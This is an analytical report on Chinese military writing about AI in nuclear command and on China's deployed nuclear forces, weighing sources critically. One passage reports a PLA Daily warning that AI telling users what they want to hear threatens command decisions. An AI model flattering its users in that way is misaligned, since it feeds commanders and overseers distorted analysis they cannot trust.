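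The purges also do not break the promise as the writers worded it. They argue that a *human* must decide, and a newly promoted lieutenant general meets that condition and can bear responsibility just as well as Zhang Youxia. Lim reads them as defending *experienced* commanders, which is a different claim and is hard to reconcile with the 2021 complaint about relying on experience. The purges may still weaken the promise in practice. Officers who lack experience and have seen their superiors disappear have good reason to accept whatever the software recommends, since a decision that follows it is easier to defend afterwards.

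Lim's argument about data is stronger. Decision-support software that draws on readiness reports, personnel records and logistics figures will repeat any lies in them, and officers frightened by the purges have more reason to lie. The leadership knows that officers do this, and new disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". PLA Daily writers often discuss bad training data, and they discuss false reporting in 50 to 70 articles a year, but Lim found no article that connected the pressure of the purges to the data that military AI would learn from. Lim acknowledges that the writers may see the connection but be unable to print it. Editors would be unlikely to publish such a criticism of Xi whether or not writers saw the connection, so the lack of articles is weak evidence of what officers think.

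According to the South China Morning Post, a 2026 PLA Daily article called AI's habit of telling users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly wrong, a severe threat to command decisions. A commander who keeps the final say could then receive flattering reports from subordinates and a flattering analysis of those reports from the software.

The effect on nuclear decisions would depend on the kind of data. Lim considers systems that learn mainly from sensors much less exposed, because their data doesn't come from readiness reports that people can inflate. By that reasoning, a missile-warning system would be fairly safe from this problem, though not from technical errors. Software used to inform China's leaders how many missiles were ready to fire, or had survived an attack, would be more exposed, because some of its data would come from the missile units themselves.

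## Articles by individual officers and scholars

The boldest Chinese writing on military AI appears mostly in journals. Officers and academics writing for journals don't have to satisfy a committee, so they publish ideas that no textbook contains, including some about AI and nuclear forces. Foreign writers often quote these articles, but tend to attribute them to "the PLA" or "Beijing" instead of naming the author.

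### Zhu Xiaoqian on automated decisions

Major General Zhu Xiaoqian heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, which specializes in communications and ground force command. In the summer of 2026 Zhu published an article in China Military Science (中国军事科学), the journal of the Academy of Military Science. According to Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site Internetua, Zhu wanted the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data and display the situation in real time. Algorithms would then produce the best plans, and AI would automate decisions in real time.

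The last step may not contradict PLA Daily's standing position that a person decides, although it appears to. "Automating decisions" can mean letting software change a radio's frequency when an enemy jams it, or letting software choose where to send a division. Communications networks already do the first kind of thing, and Zhu's university works on such networks. The wording is also uncertain. Syzov's links and picture come from Bloomberg, so the phrase was probably translated from Chinese into English and then into Ukrainian. PLA writers distinguish 辅助决策 (assisting decisions) from 自主决策 (making them autonomously), and a translator who dropped the first two characters would make software that helps people decide sound like software that decides for them.

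Zhu's article was mainly about cognitive warfare, which it put at the core of advanced combat power. Zhu also wanted the PLA to concentrate on hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems, so that fairly small investments would give China "unique" capabilities for strategic deterrence. The PLA uses "strategic deterrence" for conventional as well as nuclear weapons, and the weapons Zhu listed are mostly conventional. Syzov's account does not mention nuclear command.

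The same issue carried an article by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology. They proposed that people and machines make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draft plans. The journal therefore published proposals for both automation and assistance. According to Syzov's headline, the Chinese military confirmed AI's leading role in future wars, but a general and a few academics had only recommended what the PLA should do.

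### General AI and deterrence

In early 2025, two pairs of writers with PLA ties published opposing views on whether AI strengthens deterrence. Morris and Gao (2025) present the two views together in *PLA Watch #1*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis.

In a PLA Daily article, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could deter without the authority to fire. Hu is one of the PLA's most eminent theorists. According to a translator's introduction to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Xi personally signed the order awarding him a merit citation, and his audio course on the science of war had 33 million plays by 2020.

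The text is far more tentative than its author's reputation might suggest. Its section headings are questions about whether AGI will make war disappear, change war's nature or overturn the theory of war, and the answers are mostly "perhaps". Rong and Hu reason through one danger. If AGI favours the attacker, striking first becomes the best defence, and both sides know it. But they were writing about a technology that didn't exist yet, and the editor's afterword ends with the question of where AGI is heading. The translator found no visible follow-up. PLA writers spent 2025 and 2026 on practical matters such as procurement and using DeepSeek's models.

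Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun were more hopeful in an article for Foreign Affairs Review, the journal of China Foreign Affairs University, a civilian institution. According to Morris and Gao, Zhang and Du argued that AI can help a state read its opponent, send clearer threats and decide faster, and can make up for older methods that work badly against some opponents. They conceded that machine-learning systems are opaque, so each side would struggle to judge what the other's AI can do, and that AI weapons may give an advantage to whoever strikes first. They wanted arms control to cover AI.

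Zhang and Du borrowed much of their hopeful argument from Alex Wilner, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, Western scholars of deterrence, two of whom had written in 2021 on how AI could strengthen nuclear stability. Anyone who quotes the Chinese article as a PLA theory of AI deterrence may therefore be attributing a Western theory to the PLA.

Morris and Gao treat the two articles only as evidence of a debate within the PLA about how AI affects deterrence. Neither article is about who would launch China's missiles.

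### AI in the nuclear forces

Some Chinese articles link AI directly to nuclear forces. Han Hongtao's 2022 article in National Defence Technology (国防科技), a journal of the National University of Defense Technology, discusses AI's potential applications in nuclear combat systems and their effects. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites it for a list of three important areas: AI in nuclear command and communications, weapons with more autonomy, and AI in conventional systems that share networks with nuclear ones. The article's Chinese title includes the word "potential" (潜在) and ends in 浅析, roughly "a preliminary look", which is more tentative than the wording a planning document would use.

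In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Saalman summarizes, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could do harm merely by making nuclear retaliation doubtful. If American software could follow mobile launchers between hiding places, an attacker would have a cheaper and safer option than before, and the defender's leaders would come under pressure to fire first. Or the defender might build more dangerous weapons to compensate, and the resulting race could lead countries to deploy unsafe AI.

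They then considered how a defender could respond. It could attack the sensors that look for its missiles, fool the recognition software with adversarial networks (AI built to deceive other AI), use decoys and other deception, or harden its silos. They admitted that such measures could deepen the other side's suspicions and lead to accidental escalation. They also thought that better reconnaissance may calm governments that distrust each other by giving them reliable information, and that AI could help inspectors verify disarmament.

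This is heavily hedged think-tank analysis by two academics who did not command missile forces. It is useful because the fear behind it is common.

Scholars can also cite a single article for opposite conclusions. In 2022 Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University wrote about AI and global strategic stability. Saalman cites the article for ways AI might reduce nuclear risk, including more reliable early warning and improved "autonomous nuclear delivery platforms". Yuan cites it for the dangers, including rushed decisions, biased data and software whose reasoning neither side can follow. Both uses are fair, but each presents only part of Zhang's view.

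Civilian scholars disagree with one another just as widely, so selective citation could support almost any account of the Chinese position. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), of China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, concluded that AI strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence and does not affect nuclear stability. Huang Zhong (2020), a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, predicted that countries ahead in AI would become more inclined to use or threaten to use strategic nuclear weapons, while those losing an intelligentized war would be tempted to use tactical ones. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, expected AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because the technology spreads easily and is hard to trace.

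All the works in the table below are personal arguments, and nothing suggests that any of them received the kind of senior review that the 2013 edition did. The answers to the other test questions vary from work to work.

| Work | Issued by | Prescribes or explores | What higher-ranking texts repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Xiaoqian, 2026 | The Academy's journal | Prescribes | Wider use of AI, but not automated decisions |
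| Rong and Hu, 2025 | The military newspaper | Explores | Human control, but not AGI as a deterrent |
| Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, 2025 | A civilian university's journal | Mostly explores | The value of clear signals, but not AI's part in sending them |
| Han Hongtao, 2022 | A military university's journal | Explores | Nothing definite |
| Chen and Zhu Rongsheng, 2018 | A civilian university's research centre | Explores | The fear that China could not retaliate |

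Only Zhu's article makes clear recommendations to the PLA, and the most striking of them has the least support from higher authorities.

### The New York Times review

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the review's main finding, that Chinese researchers fear AI will let American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster, so that too few survive to hit back. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wrote to the newspaper that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing.

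The significance of the number depends heavily on how Buckley chose the studies. Stanciuc calls them "recent" and gives no other criterion. Emad Eldin Ibrahim (2026), writing in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, adds that they came from both military and civilian institutions. Neither account gives the search terms or the number of authors who thought the danger exaggerated. If Buckley looked for studies of American AI and Chinese missiles, finding a hundred shows that the subject is popular, but not what share of Chinese strategists are worried. An annotated bibliography, such as Su and Yuan (2023) in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, lets a sceptic look up each author.

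Even so, the central fear appears in the 2013 textbook (in a version about missile defence and conventional strikes), in Chen and Zhu's 2018 report, and now in a large set of studies from different institutions. Together, these sources make it safe to call the fear a widespread view among Chinese specialists, which no single article could have established.

The figure that made the headlines is another matter. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science looked at AI in *American* nuclear decision-making. Such decisions have traditionally taken 15 to 30 minutes, and the two researchers wrote that "the United States could compress" them into a minute and a half at most. The 90 seconds are therefore a forecast of how quickly Washington might decide. They aren't a measurement, and they aren't the time that China's leaders would have. (They also have nothing to do with the roughly 90 seconds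 that China's early-warning satellites reportedly need to detect a missile launch.)

A faster American decision wouldn't shorten the half-hour missile flight from the continental United States. Speed matters more for hunting mobile launchers. If a launcher leaves its tunnel and will be under cover again in 20 minutes, the Americans will miss it if they need 25 minutes to decide. With a decision in 90 seconds, they may catch it, provided they have a weapon close enough to arrive in the time left.

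The studies also cover China's own use of AI. Stanciuc reports that China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences. The Rocket Force sentence on page 388 of the 2020 textbook is most plausibly a call for this use of AI. Ibrahim mentions a 2026 study in which researchers from two Chinese military institutes warned against relying on AI too hastily in command. They thought that in a crisis, algorithms could amplify false data and lead commanders into disastrous decisions.

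### How the author's name drops out

The meaning of the 90-second figure changed within a week. The two researchers had written about the American process, and Stanciuc's article quotes them accurately, but the line under its headline credits "studies" from the academy and says American AI is shrinking "nuclear decision time", without saying whose. On 30 November Ibrahim opened with fears in China's military establishment that American AI would cut decision time in nuclear crises to 90 seconds. By the last paragraph, Ibrahim was presenting the compression as fact and saying that the world faced its most dangerous test since the Cuban missile crisis.

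Ibrahim credits the Times, so the shift may not have come through Stanciuc's article. The mistake occurs where "the United States" is dropped from "the United States could compress", so that the sentence can refer to anyone. The word "could" is then dropped too.

Yuan writes in the brief that, from Beijing's perspective, American military AI would undermine stability in a crisis and drive an arms race, and so raise the risk of nuclear use. The footnote to this claim reads, in full, "Chinese sources here," which is evidently a placeholder that was never filled in. The next footnote cites one article, by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), for the claim that American AI could expose China's launch facilities and upset the nuclear balance.

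Ding works at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang at Fudan University. The first page of their paper credits a grant from Shanghai's municipal programme for philosophy and social science. They argue that American military AI could invite a pre-emptive nuclear strike. The Chinese government may well agree, but the brief gives only the two academics' view and does not establish an official Chinese position.

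The brief has a related problem a page earlier, where it lists three factors that could influence nuclear use, including the degree of human control. The list is in a section on Chinese perspectives, but its footnote cites an American think-tank report first and then a 2021 PLA Daily article. Readers can't tell from the page whether the three factors come from the American report or the Chinese article.

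Claims about what AI *can* do are also sometimes restated as claims about what the PLA *is* doing. The abstract of *China’s Military Employment of Artificial Intelligence and Its Security Implications*, published in an international affairs review at George Washington University, refers to the PLA's "efforts to enhance nuclear capabilities by leveraging AI". The corresponding paragraph in the paper is almost entirely about possibilities. It says that neural networks "can bolster" nuclear capabilities and that automated launch on warning "can strengthen" the credibility of retaliation. The only activity it reports is that Chinese research institutes were increasingly working together, and with foreign ones, on neural networks for hypersonic glide vehicles. This research isn't necessarily part of a PLA nuclear programme, since such vehicles can carry conventional warheads. The paper therefore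 provides little evidence of the efforts its abstract describes.

Rong and Hu mistakenly credit the language-model wargame to Cornell University, and Morris and Gao's summary repeats the error. The mistake is harmless, but it shows that a detail can pass from a Chinese newspaper into an American newsletter without anyone checking the original study.

### When commentary becomes doctrine

There is a good case for treating individual articles as more than private opinion. The best example is "intelligentization". PLA analysts had written about the technologies behind it for years before the term appeared in the University's textbook, Xi's report to the party congress of October 2017 and the 2019 white paper. Anyone who dismissed the early articles would have missed one of the main changes in Chinese military thought.

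One can nearly always find an article that foreshadowed a given PLA doctrine, but any given article is much less likely to foreshadow a doctrine. PLA Daily alone ran 132 theory articles on military AI in 2023, and doctrine did not change with each one. Articles that led nowhere are forgotten, and nobody seems to have counted what share of articles foreshadowed later doctrine.

Some of these authors work at the institutions that write the textbooks. The two researchers behind the 90-second figure are at the Academy, and Rong and Hu are at the University. Any of them might draft a chapter of the next edition, so their articles are a reasonable guide to which ideas will be proposed for it, though the drafting team and senior reviewers may cut an idea or reduce it to a set phrase.

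The argument that publication reflects official views is strongest for Zhu, because a serving general doesn't publish in the Academy's own journal without approval. The authorities have also been tightening control over military writing. Morris and Gao describe new rules, in force since March 2025, on spreading military information online. Publication therefore shows that the PLA considers Zhu's proposal respectable, but not that it has accepted the proposal, since the same editors approved an article with a different emphasis in the same issue.

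If an idea from an article entered doctrine, there would be signs of it elsewhere. The PLA's official glossary would define it or a new edition of a textbook would teach it, without its author's name. The "PLA Daily commentator" or a ministry spokesman would start using it. Units would report training to a standard based on it, and a regulation would specify who may do what. Under the 2026 rules on theory work, the idea should also have a sponsor and an intended user, so a footnote crediting a military research project would be a small clue, just as Ding and Jiang's grant points to a civilian one.

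CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They cover, among other things, AI-enabled decision support, better sensors and software that fuses data. Such requests show more commitment than articles do, but they do not show that the PLA has working systems, and Nouwens thinks open sources are too patchy to measure how far it has integrated AI. The requests also do not reveal the rules for using a system, since software that recommends a plan would suit both Zhu and the writers who insist that a commander must choose.

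To show that the PLA had adopted the strong form of Zhu's idea, a regulation or textbook would have to name decisions that software may make without approval. Adoption would probably also lead PLA Daily to publish less about the commander's final authority, but Lim's counts show no such decline up to 2025.

For nuclear command, the evidence would be much harder to see. The Central Military Commission is very unlikely to publish a rule letting software take part in a launch decision, and the Jamestown Foundation's argument that launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process warning data is an inference about motives. Official wording may be more useful to watch. In April 2026 the foreign ministry still cited what Xi and Biden had affirmed about human control. If Beijing dropped that reference from its next report while military journals kept publishing articles like Han's,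 those articles would deserve much more weight than they do now.

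## What the deployed forces say about the texts

China had been building missile silos in its northern deserts for about five months when the University's textbook called for a "lean and effective" nuclear force in August 2020. Anyone with satellite images can now check parts of the textbooks against what China has built.

### What outsiders can count

China has never published the size of its arsenal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimated it at about 620 warheads in July. Choi (2026), in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, reported in June that SIPRI's estimate was also 620. The Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), puts the total in the low 600s through 2024. The department thinks production has slowed but still expects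 China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

The agreement among the three figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Outsiders can't see warheads, so Kristensen and colleagues count launchers and estimate how many warheads China has made for each type. Their total matches the Pentagon's only if they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda have also written SIPRI's nuclear estimates for years. An error in American intelligence could therefore have passed into all three figures.

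Silos are much easier to count. The team found 350 new ones on commercial satellite images. Of these, 320 are in three desert fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin, and are for solid-fuel intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The other 30 are for the older, liquid-fuelled DF-5. It is harder to tell whether the silos hold missiles. The Department of War thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of the desert silos. The independent team saw no widespread loading in images from several companies, though crews could have loaded missiles when no commercial satellite was overhead.

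China calls its early-warning satellites communications test satellites, so outsiders have to infer their purpose. Gorgoń's *Launch on warning* (2026), an article in the Polish defence press, gives estimates of three to five early-warning satellites. It also cites a July 2025 study in which David Logan and Phillip Saunders counted at least seven large warning radars at six sites.

| What | Latest figure | Source and date | How it is known |
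|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | About 620 | Kristensen and colleagues, July 2026 | Estimated from launchers and checked against the Pentagon's total |
| New silos | 350 | Kristensen and colleagues, July 2026 | Counted on commercial satellite images |
| New silos holding missiles | More than 100 | Department of War, December 2025 | Unpublished intelligence |
| Missiles on alert | No public figure | None | Descriptions of drills and duty units |
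| Early-warning satellites | Probably five in early 2025 | Kristensen and colleagues, July 2026 | Observed launches, with the purpose inferred |
| Large warning radars | At least seven | Logan and Saunders, July 2025, cited by Gorgoń | Researchers' count of radar stations |

### Launching before impact

The Academy's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* said that China could launch its missiles before an enemy's warheads exploded, if the conditions were right. China had few of the necessary sensors then. Its satellites can now reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes, according to the Department of War. With a flight time of half an hour, that leaves about 26 minutes to check the warning, decide, send the order and launch the missiles.

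Chinese reports put the range of the big radars at around 4,000 kilometres, Gorgoń writes, and an ICBM's warhead covers that distance in about ten minutes. Leaders who insisted on radar confirmation might therefore have to wait two-thirds of the flight for it.

The Rocket Force has practised firing quickly. In December 2024 it launched several ICBMs in rapid succession from a training centre. Kristensen and colleagues describe an exercise in November 2021 in which a battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the crews to launch on the spot. The Chinese account didn't specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

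At the September 2025 parade, China showed a missile canister marked DF-31BJ. The J probably stands for 井 (*jing*), the Chinese word for a silo. The marking supports the view that the desert silos are for solid-fuel missiles, which crews don't have to fuel before firing, but it doesn't show that any silo is on alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons At China’s 2025 Victory Day Parade* lists four silo-based types of long-range missile and five road-mobile types, which can survive by hiding.

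None of this shows that China's leaders have decided to launch on warning, since a force that would fire only after being hit also needs warning and speed. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that launch on warning violates a no-first-use policy and called on every nuclear power to abandon it. His official statement of policy carries more authority than the Academy's textbook, but China has built most of the relevant hardware since he made it.

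The forces are therefore consistent with the option described in the 2013 passage, but they don't show whether China has adopted it. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), published by an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concludes that China is probably adopting such a posture while still keeping to no first use. The silos support this conclusion, because an enemy knows exactly where each one is, and a missile inside is safest if it launches before the enemy's warhead arrives. But silos are also useful to a country that plans to launch only after being hit, because an attacker who can't tell the full ones from the empty ones may have to aim at all of them.

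Missiles at sea would reduce the pressure to launch early. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. It was probably a JL-2, which had not been tested at full range before. The JL-2 can't reach the continental United States from waters near China, and the Pentagon believes the navy has already replaced it with the longer-range JL-3. The submarines are also noisy by American and Russian standards. The test is weak evidence that China could still retaliate if it lost its silos.

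### Permanent high alert

The University's 2020 textbook calls for permanent high alert in the Rocket Force. If that means keeping every nuclear missile armed and ready, the available evidence suggests China doesn't do so. Kristensen and colleagues think China still stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. According to The Washington Times (2026), the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Dancers at the Knife's Edge*, a study of how the Rocket Force handles warheads, describes a central facility in the Qinling Mountains.

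The Pentagon's 2024 report described some units at heightened readiness and others with launchers, missiles and warheads kept apart. It also described "high alert duty" drills in which a battalion stands ready to launch rapidly. Perhaps the textbook's word "permanent" refers to a duty roster under which at least one battalion is always ready but most are not.

A crew whose warhead is still in a depot can't launch within half an hour. But a nuclear attack would probably follow a crisis or a conventional war, which would give the leadership time to raise the alert and have crews mount the warheads. Kristensen and colleagues write that at the highest alert level, designated base commanders have the authority to launch once they receive the formal order from the Central Military Commission. By that point, China could launch on warning, so the foreign ministry's "moderate" peacetime alert is compatible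 with a plan to do so in a crisis.

Actual readiness can also differ from readiness on paper. In early 2024 American officials disclosed intelligence that the lids on some silos didn't work properly. The independent team later saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably because crews were repairing or replacing the lids. The team also doubts that Xi would readily give Rocket Force units warheads in peacetime after purging the force's leaders. The observed force fits the roster reading of the textbook but is hard to reconcile with the literal one, and outsiders don't know how many missiles are armed on a normal day.

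### A "lean and effective" force

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Hui Zhang, 2026) estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, so the arsenal has more than doubled in seven years. The new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based ICBMs and equal about three-quarters of the American ICBM force. A force of this size is hard to call "lean" in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't contradict the textbook, which set no number.

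Some simple arithmetic shows how far "effective" can stretch. Let *N* be the number of warheads, *s* the share that survives an attack, and *p* the share of survivors that gets through missile defences. The number that reaches its targets is

*N* × *s* × *p*

If China's leadership wants 30 warheads to reach their targets, it needs 75 when half survive a first strike and 80 percent of those get through missile defenses, but 400 when only 15 percent survive and half of those get through. These percentages are invented, but they show that a government can multiply its arsenal without changing what it wants the arsenal to do.

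The phrase would be even less accurate if China had 1,000 warheads by the end of 2030, as the Pentagon forecasts, but that forecast is uncertain. China would have to add about 85 warheads a year, compared with an average of 47 since 2019. Earlier American forecasts were far too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s.

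### A new doctrine or an old one resized

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found experts divided over whether China was responding to American missile defences and precision weapons or pursuing a more ambitious agenda. Zhang argues that China was responding, and that it has always sized its nuclear force against whichever country its leaders saw as the main threat.

After border clashes in 1969, China's main adversary was the Soviet Union. By the 1980s Chinese leaders believed they could strike back at Soviet cities, and they stopped building up their nuclear force and producing fissile material. The force could do very little to the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and Xi's military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force. The standard was still a reliable ability to strike back, but the United States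 was farther away, had missile defences and could destroy much of a small force on the ground.

The halt in the 1980s is the best evidence for this theory, since a government that wanted parity or prestige would have had little reason to stop. The theory also explains why China needed so many new ICBMs, because most of its warheads in 2019 were on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States. Its weakness is that a sense of threat can justify almost any size of force. It does imply that growth should level off once leaders trust the force to survive an attack and get past missile defenses, but new American interceptors could keep delaying that.

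The rival view is that China has abandoned its old restraint. Senior American officers have said that it seeks to match or even surpass the United States in some areas. Lee and Lee (2025) argue in *Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States* that Beijing wants the psychological effect of a rapid and deliberately opaque build-up to subdue opponents without fighting.

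The shorter-range weapons are better evidence of a break than the number of silos. Even 1,500 warheads, the highest figure the Pentagon has projected for 2035, would be less than half the current American stockpile. The Department of War thinks China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, which would suit limited counterstrikes on military targets. It names the DF-26, a missile that can reach Guam, as a suitable carrier. A country that only wanted to threaten retaliation against American cities would not need such warheads. The department also believes that Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear forces to keep other countries out of a conventional war, which would go beyond the limits in the 2013 edition.

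Zhang gives the better explanation of the ICBMs. The case for a break is stronger for regional weapons, but it rests on American judgements that the Pentagon qualifies with "probably". Interest in small warheads also isn't entirely new, since the PLA proposed tactical nuclear weapons when it feared a Soviet invasion. Whatever the motive, a larger force gives China more freedom of action in a war over Taiwan.

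If Zhang has the date right, the leadership settled the scale of the new force at least four years before the University published its textbook. The people who wrote the textbook may not have known, or they may have kept the decision out of a book on open sale. Either way, it gave readers no warning of the biggest nuclear building programme in China's history, which was then secret, and it might have left out AI in nuclear command in the same way.

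### AI in warning and command

The Department of War describes China's nuclear warning satellites, radars and drills without mentioning AI. It does discuss AI as a way to speed up decisions in "multi-domain precision warfare", the PLA's concept for defeating the American military with networked joint forces. This discussion is evidence about command in general, and the department doesn't apply it to nuclear launches.

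The observable evidence of AI in missile warning consists mainly of research papers. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes Chinese studies that combine data from several sensors to recognize ballistic missiles, some using neural networks. One team worked at a PLA missile test complex at Korla, where China also has a large warning radar. Researchers at the air force's early-warning academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. These papers show what PLA specialists are trying to do, but they don't show which systems command centres actually use.

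Richter and Tom also infer how China checks a warning. The United States requires two different kinds of sensor, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, to confirm an attack separately, a rule called dual phenomenology. Chinese researchers often prefer fusion, in which software combines the sensors' measurements into one assessment. Fusion is faster and works better with noisy data or a broken sensor, but it can hide which sensor detected what.

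The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a satellite and a radar each raise a false alarm once in a thousand trials, independently of each other. Both will do so together about once in a million trials. If a flaw in the software that merges their data makes it falsely report an attack once in ten thousand trials, the combined system will raise false alarms about a hundred times as often as the separate check, and better sensors won't fix that.

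Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a dual-sensor rule and is unlikely to have automated retaliation, though they concede that outsiders can't assess the rule with high confidence. Their evidence that the rule doesn't exist is thin, since the PLA is unlikely to publish its launch procedures in an engineering journal. The evidence against China having automated retaliation is somewhat better. It includes the statement by Xi and Biden on human control and a 2021 PLA Daily article that cited false alarms in 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automation. But this is still evidence of attitudes, and no outsider has observed the launch procedure.

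The deployed hardware can't show what rules China follows for ordering a nuclear launch. The Department of War believes the radars can probably corroborate a satellite's alert, so China appears to have the equipment for a dual-sensor rule, but it may not have adopted one. China's leaders might wait for an explosion before ordering a launch, or they might order one based on a program's warning that an attack was under way. In principle, a program could even send the launch signal by itself. The silo, the missile and the cables could look the same in each case, and engineers could replace the program overnight without any change that a satellite could photograph.

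Exercises provide only a little more evidence. The launches of December 2024 showed that crews could fire several missiles quickly, but not who gave the order, what information that person had, or whether the PLA had set the launch time days in advance.

No program can launch a warhead stored in a depot, because people first have to move it and mount it on a missile. That safeguard would disappear once crews armed their missiles in a crisis.
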